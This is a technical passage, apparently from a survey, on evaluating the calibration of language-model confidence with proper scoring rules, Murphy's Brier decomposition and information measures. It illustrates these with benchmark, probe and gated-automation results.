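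The previous section's penalized test, which gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts t/(1−t) points for a wrong one, involves the same decision on a different scale. Multiplying its points by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, which matches the charges above.

That suggests how to combine the tests into one score. A model that reports q answers at every cut-off below q and abstains at every cut-off above it. We can therefore add up its points from t = 0 to t = q, with a weight of 2(1 − t):

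Right answer: ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²

Wrong answer: −∫₀^q 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q²

The score for each answer is its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus its Brier score.

The honest reporter's result confirms this. When the cut-off is below 0.6, it answers every question, which adds 0.540 to its average. When the cut-off is between 0.6 and 0.9, it answers only the easy questions, which adds 0.045. The total is 0.585, which equals its accuracy of 0.75 minus its Brier score of 0.165.

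Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. If the weight is continuous and positive and the first integral is finite, the honest report is the unique best one under the combined score. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive the Brier result differently in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They rescale the test so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and abstaining earns 2t − 1, then average over all cut-offs with equal weight.

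The correctness term matters because the Brier score alone, like calibration error, is perfect for wrong answers reported at 0. With the term included, the expected score of an honest report is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, the chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes a reward of this form for training models. The paper proves that honest reporting is best under correctness minus any proper score, since the correctness term doesn't depend on the report. It also treats the separate question of whether the model should give its best answer.

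### Choosing the weights

An honest report gets the best expected score under every strictly proper rule. But two such rules can rank a pair of dishonest or poorly informed models differently, because their weights differ.

The log score's unlimited penalty is useful if a confident mistake could be disastrous, but it lets a few answers dominate the result. One wrong answer reported at 0.9999 adds 0.092 to the average log score over 100 answers, about a fifth of the honest reporter's score, and at most 0.01 to the Brier score. The answer key may also be wrong. If a model answered every SimpleQA question correctly at 0.9999, but errors in the key caused 3% of its answers to be marked wrong, roughly the share of faulty items, its log score would be 0.28 and its Brier score 0.03.

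Language models often report exactly 100%, which makes the log score infinite after a single mistake. Evaluators avoid this by capping the reports, but then the cap affects the result.

The Behavioral Alignment Score, or BAS, has the same difficulty. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) designed it for language models in *BAS* by averaging the penalized test evenly over all cut-offs. A right answer scores q and a wrong one scores q + ln(1 − q). Higher is better, with a maximum of 1 and no minimum. The expected score is q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope is (p − q)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, so BAS is strictly proper for any answer that is not certain to be right. The honest reporter scores 0.452, the base-rate reporter 0.403, the inflated reporter 0.310 and the always-certain reporter −0.161. Never answering scores 0, so users who trusted the always-certain reporter's numbers would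 on average do worse than if they rejected every answer.

The three scores give different importance to users with extreme cut-offs. The table shows each score's weight on the costs in Schervish's formula, relative to its weight at a cut-off of 0.5.

| Score | Weight w(t) | At t = 0.01 | At t = 0.5 | At t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log | 1/(t(1 − t)) | 25 | 1 | 25 |
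| BAS | 1/(1 − t) | 0.5 | 1 | 50 |

BAS therefore penalizes overconfidence much more than underconfidence. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues give the example of two models that each have one right answer and one wrong one. The first reports 0.999 on both answers, and the second reports 0.001 on both. Both models have a Brier score of 0.50 and a log score of 3.45, but the first has a BAS of −2.45 and the second has a BAS of 0.0005. Someone who used the second model would miss a right answer but hardly ever act on a wrong one.

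They tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3, on SimpleQA, medical exam questions and competition mathematics. On SimpleQA, all twelve had negative scores. Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had almost the same accuracy (about 20%) and expected calibration error (68.1 and 68.8 points). But Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because more of Llama's wrong answers had confidence close to 1. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI agents, whose stated and sampled confidence had large negative scores because both were near their maximum on failed attempts.

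The size of these numbers depends partly on the cap of 0.9999 on the reports. With that cap, a wrong answer reported at 100% scores −8.2, whereas with a cap of 0.999999 it would have scored −12.8. BAS and the log score were also highly correlated across the models and tests, because today's models are overconfident far more often than underconfident and both scores penalize overconfidence heavily. The reason to prefer BAS over the log score is more its interpretation than any difference in these results.

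### Does an average over all users suit anyone?

A hospital or a bank may know roughly which cut-off it will use, so the others matter little to it. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, notes that the Brier score counts a 90% cut-off as much as a 5% one, even for a person who uses only one of them. Flores and colleagues discuss an earlier version of this objection from medicine. Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that the Brier score gives weight to trade-offs that no clinician would consider plausible.

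The four reporters support the objection. The base-rate reporter beats the inflated one on the Brier score, the log score and BAS. But a user with a cut-off of 0.87 loses about 6.7 points for each wrong answer they accept. The base-rate reporter never reaches that cut-off, so it scores 0. Only the inflated reporter's easy answers reach it, so that reporter scores 45 − 5 × 6.7, or about 11.5 points. This user should prefer the inflated reporter, even though all three averages rank it lower.

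However, the honest reporter also earns 11.5 points at that cut-off, and no other way of reporting the same knowledge earns more on average at any cut-off, so misreporting can't help a model under any set of weights. The objection is therefore about how to rank imperfect models, and evaluators can address it by choosing weights that reflect the decisions they care about.

Zhu and colleagues do this for medical risk predictions. If failing to treat a sick patient is seven times as bad as treating a healthy one, the best cut-off is a risk of 1/8, and they suggest weights that peak there. They prefer a spread of weights to a single cut-off because patients differ. For example, a younger cancer patient might reasonably choose aggressive surgery at a 10% risk that the disease will progress, and an older one only at 20%. At a predicted risk of 15%, surgery should then be recommended to the younger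 patient but not the older one. Their weights are positive at every cut-off, so the score remains strictly proper.

Flores and colleagues instead average only over a range of plausible cut-offs, such as 5% to 20%. This is easier to explain to a clinician, but the score is no longer strictly proper. It can't distinguish a report of 0.3 from one of 0.99, because every user with a cut-off in that range would act on both.

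A general-purpose language model has users with very different stakes, which is a reason to keep the weights broad. The choice of weights may also matter less for ranking models than for their individual scores. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues recalculated BAS for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Grok-3 with two sets of weights that favored high cut-offs. GPT-4o's score on the mathematics problems fell from −5.06 to −13.61 under the stricter set, but the three models kept the same order on all three tests. Three models are too few to show that this generally holds.

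### Should the score cover the other answers?

A confidence report covers only the answer the model gave. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that this discards information about the rest of the model's belief. In his example, two models each give a probability of 40% to C, the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The first puts 59% on the wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", while the second puts 21% on the wrong options and 39% on "I don't know". Burns considers the second model more trustworthy, but a score that used only the 40% would treat them as equal.

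His alternative, the Distributional Correctness Score, subtracts the total probability of the wrong answers from the probability of the right one, then multiplies the result by 1 minus the probability of "I don't know". The first model scores −0.19 and the second +0.12. In tests of six fairly small models on twelve benchmarks, every model had a negative average score on half the benchmarks.

Burns says that the score is deliberately not proper, so a model can raise its expected score by misreporting its confidence. Suppose a model assigns A a 0.6 chance of being right and B a 0.4 chance. If it reports those probabilities, it scores 0.2 when A is right and −0.2 when B is right, for an expected score of 0.04. If it puts everything on A, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. When no answer has a chance above one half, the best response is to put everything on "I don't know". The score therefore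 has the same incentives as a penalized test with a cut-off of 0.5, and a model that maximized it would never report partial confidence in an answer.

Burns defends this by arguing that exam questions have settled answers, so the true probability of C is 1 and it makes no sense to ask for a frequency. But a confidence report describes the chance that an answer is right given the information the model has, and an evaluator can compare many such reports with how often the answers are right. A doctor's 70% diagnosis is useful in the same way, although the patient either has the disease or doesn't.

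An evaluator could also distinguish his two models with a single number, the model's confidence in its answer given that it chose to answer. "I don't know" can't be the right option, so the 39% that the second model assigns to it is the chance that the model will abstain. When that model does answer, it picks C with a probability of 0.40/0.61, or about 66%, compared with about 40% for the first model.

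The objection is partly right, because a user deciding what to check next may want to know the second most likely answer, and a single number can't supply it. The evaluator can then ask for a probability for each option and apply a proper rule to the whole list, since the Brier and log scores both have versions for more than two outcomes. Making a model consider other answers can also improve the single number. When Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues asked for three candidate answers with probabilities and then scored only the most likely one, Llama 3.3's BAS on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25.

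### ConfidenceBench: a benchmark with a proper score

ConfidenceBench uses the Brier score as its main measure. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote its 200 multiple-choice questions, which have four options each, and keep them private so that models can't train on them. Fifty test spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Fifty require precise arithmetic, and fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known text. The last fifty are meant to be unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026.

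The prompt requires an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that the answer is correct. It defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times. One human volunteer also answered them all, with internet access and one minute per question.

Someone who guesses at random and honestly reports 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which is the benchmark's baseline. A refusal counts as this kind of guess. The table shows some of the results, with the last two columns calculated from the published accuracies and Brier scores. The first of these columns gives the Brier score a model would get if it reported its overall accuracy on every question.

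| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant report | Accuracy minus Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.649 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.657 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.596 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.600 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.572 |
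| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.481 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.186 |
| Random guesser | 25.0% | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.063 |

The Brier ranking differs from the accuracy ranking in several places. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro are about equally accurate, but Gemini's Brier score is much worse, and no better than if it had reported 69% every time. The human volunteer was less accurate than eight of the models and had a better Brier score than all but two. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst on both measures. Most of its reports were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was severely overconfident about the spatial and word questions.

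ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasize that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. That conclusion is shaky as a reading of the Brier scores. Claude Opus 4.6 is ahead only before rounding, and the scores varied between runs by much more than that. The Brier score also mixes calibration with other things, which the next section separates. A comparison with the constant report is more telling. Claude's reports improved on it by 0.079 and Gemini's by 0.040, so Claude's numbers added more information about which of its answers were right.

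By the Brier score alone, five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, which scores 0.1875. But the guesser scores well because it is usually wrong and reports a suitably low chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% gets a worse score, 0.24. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only when forecasters face the same situations. Two models that give different answers to the same question are forecasting different events, since each is estimating the chance that its own answer is right. When the score includes correctness, as in the last column, even Flash-Lite is well ahead of the guesser.

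The same problem affects refusals. A model that gives its best answer with an honest 50% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.1875 if it refuses. Refusing gives a better expected score whenever the answer's chance of being right is between 25% and 75%. Nothing suggests that the models were exploiting this. Most refusals came from the word questions, usually because a model declined to reproduce copyrighted text, and GPT-5 Nano, which refused most often, refused only 18.7% of questions. But training a model to lower its ConfidenceBench score would reward it for withholding answers. If the score were accuracy minus the Brier score, answering would be better whenever the chance of being right is above 25%.

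Strong models usually reported 25% confidence on the unknowable questions, as the prompt suggested for a guess, but they were right far more often than that. The correct options were probably easier to guess than their author intended. Outsiders can't check this because the questions are private.

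## What do reliability and resolution each measure?

The inflated reporter has a worse Brier score (0.200) than the base-rate reporter (0.1875), which gives every answer the same number. Yet the inflated reporter's numbers separate easy questions from hard ones, and the base-rate reporter's do not. The Brier score hides this because it combines two properties: how closely the numbers match actual success rates, and how well they sort answers into likely right and likely wrong. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them:

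Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the model's overall accuracy.

### Deriving the split

To compute reliability and resolution, we first group the answers that have the same reported confidence. Let wₖ be group k's share of all answers, qₖ the group's reported confidence, aₖ the share of its answers that were right, and a the overall accuracy.

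Each right answer in the group costs (1 − qₖ)² and each wrong one costs qₖ², so the group's average loss is

aₖ(1 − qₖ)² + (1 − aₖ)qₖ² = (qₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ).

This is the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, with observed accuracy in place of the true probability. Averaging over the groups gives

Brier score = Σ wₖ(qₖ − aₖ)² + Σ wₖaₖ(1 − aₖ).

The first sum is the reliability term. The second is the loss that would remain if the model had reported each group's actual accuracy. To split it further, *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) uses the law of total variance: the variance of all the outcomes equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance between the groups' averages. Outcomes of 1 and 0 with a share a of 1s have a variance of a(1 − a), so

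Σ wₖaₖ(1 − aₖ) = a(1 − a) − Σ wₖ(aₖ − a)².

Substituting this into the previous equation gives Murphy's result:

Brier score = Σ wₖ(qₖ − aₖ)² − Σ wₖ(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The three parts are reliability, resolution and uncertainty, in that order. For the inflated reporter,

reliability = 0.5 × (0.99 − 0.90)² + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.60)² = 0.0353

resolution = 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.75)² + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.75)² = 0.0225.

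All four reporters have an accuracy of 75%, so their uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

| Reporter | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.1650 | 0.70 |
| Always-certain | 0.0576 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.2451 | 0.50 |
| Base-rate | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |
| Inflated | 0.0353 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.2003 | 0.70 |

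Resolution can't exceed uncertainty, which is 0.1875 here, and it would reach that maximum only if every group were entirely right or entirely wrong. The honest reporter's resolution is 12% of the maximum, because the model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either the easy or the hard group.

### Relabeling can fix reliability but not resolution

The formula for resolution doesn't contain the reported number qₖ, so resolution depends only on how the reports divide the answers into groups. Someone who knew the inflated reporter's record could replace every 0.99 with 0.90 and every 0.85 with 0.60, which would make its reports identical to the honest reporter's. The same recalibration would turn the always-certain reporter into the base-rate one. Recalibration couldn't improve the base-rate reporter, because all its answers are in one group. *Miscalibrated AI improves human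 calibration* (2026) describes resolution as the variance of the reports after recalibration.

In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2009) proves that every strictly proper score can be split similarly. He also proves that if we can calculate forecaster B's reports from forecaster A's, then A has at least as much resolution as B. But when reports are miscalibrated, the better-informed forecaster may still get a worse total score. This happens to the inflated reporter, whose reliability term of 0.0353 exceeds its resolution of 0.0225.

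The better choice of reporter depends on whether the user can correct the numbers. Someone who takes each number at face value does better on average with the base-rate reporter. A developer with a few hundred graded answers should prefer the inflated reporter and use those answers to correct its numbers, provided future questions resemble the graded ones.

AUROC also ignores the size of the reported confidences. Of the 75 right answers, 60% are easy, and of the 25 wrong ones, 20% are. If we draw one of each, the right answer is easy and the wrong one hard with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. They have the same difficulty with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, and these ties count half. The honest and inflated reporters therefore both have an AUROC of 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70.

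Unlike resolution, AUROC depends on the order of the numbers. Suppose a reporter swapped its labels, giving 0.60 to easy answers and 0.90 to hard ones. Its resolution would still be 0.0225, since the groups are the same, but its AUROC would be 0.30. In Murphy's split, the whole mistake is miscalibration, with a reliability term of 0.09.

### Comparing models with different accuracy

The uncertainty term is largest, at 0.25, when a model is right half the time, and shrinks toward zero as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475, as does one that is right 5% of the time and always reports 0.05. Both scores are lower, and so better, than the honest reporter's 0.165, although neither model's reports help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A difference in Brier score between two models may therefore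 reflect only a difference in accuracy.

The Brier skill score adjusts for this by comparing the score with that of a constant report equal to the model's own accuracy:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (a(1 − a)) = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

A perfect set of reports scores 1, and the constant report scores 0. The honest reporter scores 0.12, the base-rate reporter 0, the inflated reporter −0.07 and the always-certain reporter −0.31.

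On ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 had the same Brier score to three decimals, but Claude's reports were a bigger improvement over reporting the same confidence every time. The skill score, which measures this improvement, was 0.28 for Gemini, 0.43 for Claude, and about 0.50 for the human volunteer.

The skill score is generally improper, as noted earlier. It also doesn't measure how many answers are right, so it should be reported with accuracy. When accuracy is near 0% or 100%, the score is very sensitive to miscalibration. A model that is right 99% of the time and always reports 0.90 gets −0.82, while the same nine-point underconfidence at 75% accuracy gives −0.04.

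### Estimating the terms from a finite test

Each of Murphy's groups needs several answers with exactly the same confidence. Stated confidences usually repeat because models tend to output round numbers, but token probabilities rarely do. If all 100 answers had different confidence values, each would form its own group with an accuracy of 0 or 1. Resolution would then equal uncertainty, as if the model had perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, and reliability would equal the entire Brier score.

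Evaluators therefore group similar confidence values into bins, as *Beyond Confidence* (2026) does, and use each bin's average confidence. The three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score, because binning discards the differences within each bin. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, both reporters would appear to have zero resolution. The honest reporter's terms would add up to 0.1875, while its Brier score is 0.165. The inflated reporter's reliability term would fall from 0.0353 to 0.0289, because its two calibration errors would be averaged before squaring.

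The difference between the sum of the terms and the Brier score can matter in practice. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins and reports a usual difference of 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence. But for one model and question set, its published terms add up to 0.433 and the Brier score is 0.416, a difference of 0.017. A 2008 version of the split makes the sum exact by adding two terms for variation within bins.

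Narrower bins reduce this problem but increase errors due to chance. Suppose the honest reporter answered 100 new questions, again half easy and half hard. Its two groups would rarely be right exactly 90% and 60% of the time, and the formula would count every deviation as miscalibration. For a group of n answers with a true success rate p, the squared deviation averages p(1 − p)/n, so the reliability term would average 0.0033 rather than 0. If slight differences in confidence split the answers into ten groups of ten, it would average 0.0165. Resolution would then average about 0.037 instead of 0.0225, because chance also makes the groups look more different than they are. The Brier score itself has no such bias, because the errors in the three terms cancel.

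Calibration error has the same upward bias. For one set of confidence scores, Xi and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.015 on about 10,000 answers. In ten random samples of 500 of those answers, the ECE ranged from 0.028 to 0.053. Comparing two models' reliability terms is therefore safest with the same number of answers and the same bins for both.

Isotonic regression avoids choosing bins by hand. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, use it to find the recalibration that best fits the outcomes without ever decreasing as confidence rises. Suppose five answers have confidence 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The drop from 1 to 0 breaks the rule, so the method pools those two answers and gives both the value 0.5. The recalibrated values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The three terms then come from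 comparing Brier scores:

- The original reports score 0.15 and the recalibrated ones 0.10, so miscalibration is 0.05.
- A constant report of 0.6 scores 0.24, which is the uncertainty.
- Recalibrated reports improve on the constant by 0.14, which takes the place of resolution.

These always add up exactly: 0.05 − 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.15. According to *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), the result matches Murphy's when the groups are the distinct confidence values and accuracy never falls as confidence rises. This is true of the four reporters. The reporter with mixed-up labels would get zero resolution instead of 0.0225, because the method would merge its two groups. Zero is arguably the better score, since a user would expect answers with higher confidence to be more likely to be correct.

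Isotonic regression fits the recalibration to the same answers that it evaluates, so it does not remove chance errors. With five answers, its estimate of resolution is far higher than so few answers can support.

### Measuring confidence as information

Bröcker's general result also applies to the log score. The uncertainty term becomes the entropy of correctness, −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a), which is 0.562 for all four reporters. It measures how unpredictable a right answer is to someone who knows only the overall accuracy. The resolution term becomes the mutual information between confidence and correctness, which is the average reduction in that entropy from seeing the confidence. For the honest reporter, the average entropy within the two groups is 0.499, so its resolution is 0.063. The inflated reporter has the same resolution, and the other two have zero.

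Dividing the mutual information by the entropy of correctness gives the share of the unpredictability that confidence removes, which is 11% for the honest and inflated reporters. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, applies this measure to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model picks its words), giving 224,000 answers in total. The confidence score was the average log probability of an answer's tokens, and the scores were grouped into eight bins. Estimates of mutual information are biased upward in small samples, so Cacioli repeatedly shuffled the confidence scores among the answers, measured the information that appeared by chance, and subtracted it.

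The table shows the results for 5,000 trivia questions at a temperature of 1. The last column gives accuracy after dropping the half of the answers with the lowest confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of entropy removed | AUROC | Accuracy of the more confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.847 | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.833 | 82.8% |
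| Mistral-7B Instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.792 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.760 | 80.1% |

Gemma was the most accurate model overall, but Llama-3 Instruct overtook it after each model dropped the half of its answers it was less confident in. Of the four models, those with more informative confidence gained more accuracy from dropping answers. AUROC ranked the models in the same order as the information measure did, so here it added little beyond a clearer unit.

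Grading mistakes can badly distort these measures. Earlier versions of Cacioli's paper reported that ranking models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. But the grading program had often rejected correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences, missing 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After a correction, Mistral fell from first to third, and Cacioli withdrew the claim. About 18% of the answers that the corrected program still rejects are correct, so small differences between models remain doubtful.

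### Good calibration with little resolution

ECE averages the same gaps as the reliability term, without squaring them, so it doesn't measure resolution. Cacioli gives the example of two models. The first reports 90% confidence on every answer and is right 90% of the time. The second is right 80% of the time and reports 95% on every right answer and 60% on every wrong one. The first has an ECE of zero and the second 0.16, but the second model's confidence reports identify every error, and its Brier score is better, at 0.074 compared with 0.09.

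Stated confidence tends to resemble the first model. Yang and colleagues' *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* tested 11 models from 2024 with 17 prompts on ten question sets, and compared ECE with the split Brier score. Both measures gave broadly the same results for which datasets, models and prompts had worse calibration. The split also showed that resolution was generally low, because most models reported a narrow range of high numbers. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because they were right more often, rather than because they were less confident. If a model always reports 0.9 and its accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, its reliability term falls from 0.04 to 0, although its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

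The best prompt for large models asked for a best guess and its probability, listed sources of uncertainty to consider, and gave five examples. It reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to about 7 percentage points and slightly increased resolution. In their main results, Yang and colleagues measured informativeness by the variance of the reported numbers. This variance equals resolution when a model is calibrated, but can differ from it when the model is not. The inflated reporter's numbers have a variance of 0.0049, less than a quarter of its resolution, while random numbers would have plenty of variance but no resolution.

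*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports a case in which a different method scores best on each measure. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions. They had the models state their confidence by choosing one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and converted the labels to probabilities. They compared these with agreement among ten sampled answers. On 842 questions with measurements of both stated confidence and agreement, 28% of the answers were right.

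| | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had half the calibration error but half the resolution, and its Brier score was worse. After recalibration, it never went above 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, so it stayed fairly close to the base rate. It also depended heavily on the format. When the same models gave a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label, 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, and their rank correlation with the labels was only 0.13.

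### Hidden-state probes and stated confidence

A model may compute more information about its chances of being right than its stated confidence conveys. Researchers look for this information in the hidden state, the long list of numbers the model computes at each token. They can use a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability that the answer is right. They choose the weights by fitting the probe to many answers they have already graded.

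Xi and colleagues compared probes with stated confidence on two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Each probe reads the model's hidden state after its reasoning and just before its answer. They trained each probe on 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and tested it on 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets, with ten replies per question. The table shows the split for Qwen.

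| Questions (accuracy) | Confidence from | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (72.9%) | Model's statement | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.194 | 0.184 |
| | Probe | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.197 | 0.081 |
| EntityQuestions (26.7%) | Model's statement | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.207 | 0.455 |
| | Probe | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.196 | 0.097 |
| NQ-open (44.0%) | Model's statement | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.249 | 0.416 |
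| | Probe | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.246 | 0.177 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (6.6%) | Model's statement | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.532 |
| | Probe | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.076 |

(The uncertainty terms differ slightly within each pair because some replies contained no readable confidence number.)

The probe had better reliability and resolution on every dataset. On TriviaQA, about half of its advantage came from resolution. On EntityQuestions, most came from reliability, because the model stated high confidence even though it was usually wrong. On SimpleQA-Verified, neither method separated right answers from wrong ones. The probe had its lowest Brier score there, 0.076, but always reporting the model's accuracy as the confidence would have scored better, at 0.061. The probe's skill score was therefore −0.25, compared with 0.59 on TriviaQA.

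Most of the probe's resolution came from separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. Among different replies to the same question, its AUROC for Qwen was only 0.65. Xi and colleagues generated 32 replies to each TriviaQA question. Choosing the reply with the highest probe score was right for 77.8% of questions and choosing the most common answer was right for 77.1%, although at least one reply was right for 87.9%.

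A simple recalibration of stated confidence failed to transfer to other question sets. Isotonic regression fitted on TriviaQA reduced Qwen's ECE on other TriviaQA questions from 0.178 to 0.013. On the other three sets, average ECE was still 0.274 after the correction, and AUROC barely changed.

Xi and colleagues instead trained the model to state the probe's score, a method they call probe-guided self-distillation. They sampled 20 replies to each training question and replaced the confidence numbers in them with the probe's scores. They then used another model to reject replies whose wording clashed with the new number, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35, and fine-tuned the base model from the same family on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The finished model runs without the probe.

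| Qwen3-14B, average of the three other question sets | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| After self-distillation | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Same training, original numbers kept | 0.522 | 0.723 | 0.446 |
| Trained on each question's success rate | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| ConfTuner | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |

The version that kept the original numbers barely improved, so the new numbers account for nearly all the gain. In another version, the model learned to state the share of its 20 replies that were right. Those shares estimated its success on the training questions more accurately than the probe's scores did, but training on them gave a worse result on new questions.

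To find out why, Xi and colleagues separated the order of the labels from their values. Training on labels with the success rates' order and the probe's values gave an ECE of 0.233 on the other question sets, no better than training on the success rates alone. Labels with the probe's order and the success rates' values gave an ECE of 0.145. They suggest that a model can learn the probe's ranking because it comes from the model's own hidden state, whereas it can only memorize some of the variation in success rates.

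ConfTuner, an existing method that trains the final confidence number with a version of the Brier score, had a slightly higher ECE than self-distillation but a better AUROC and Brier score. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would choose self-distillation. The probe and the trained model shared a different weakness. On multiple-choice questions where the model picked the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options, the probe's average score was still 0.67.

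### A well-calibrated score that automates nothing

A company might let an AI system act on answers above a confidence cut-off and send the rest to a person. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) tested how much work a company could automate this way using different confidence scores. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model they used answered 10,705 questions and got 81% right. Nearly all the questions required finding a short answer in a given passage.

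For the self-score, the model wrote a probability from 0 to 1 with its answer. In a separate test, the same model judged each finished answer. The researchers also used the model's token probabilities, a small model designed for yes-or-no judgments (Laya), and a linear probe trained on about 75,000 graded answers. The last two columns show coverage, the share of answers that score above the cut-off needed for 90% or 95% of accepted answers to be right.

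| Confidence from | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-score | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Model as judge | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 57.3% | 0.2% |
| Token probabilities | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Probe | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 85.5% | 62.1% |

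The self-score tied for the lowest ECE, yet no cut-off produced a set of answers that was 90% right. The self-score took only eight values, and nearly all the answers had the same one. The probe had the highest ECE in the table but automated the most work. Its Brier score was no better than a constant report's, because its reliability and resolution terms almost canceled out.

The probe's miscalibration was easy to correct. Alves and Vermeersch used Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve that maps the old scores to new ones without changing their order. This reduced the probe's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, the best of any method. The self-score's Brier score stayed at 0.15.

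Resolution doesn't fully predict coverage either. Laya and the judge model both had a resolution of 0.029, but Laya could automate 57.3% of the work at 90% accuracy and the judge only 0.5%. The judge gave only 13 different values, which left few possible cut-offs. Laya's scores varied smoothly, but too many wrong answers had very high scores, so its coverage fell sharply at the 95% target. Resolution can miss these problems because it averages over all the answers, while coverage at a strict accuracy target depends on the few with the highest confidence.

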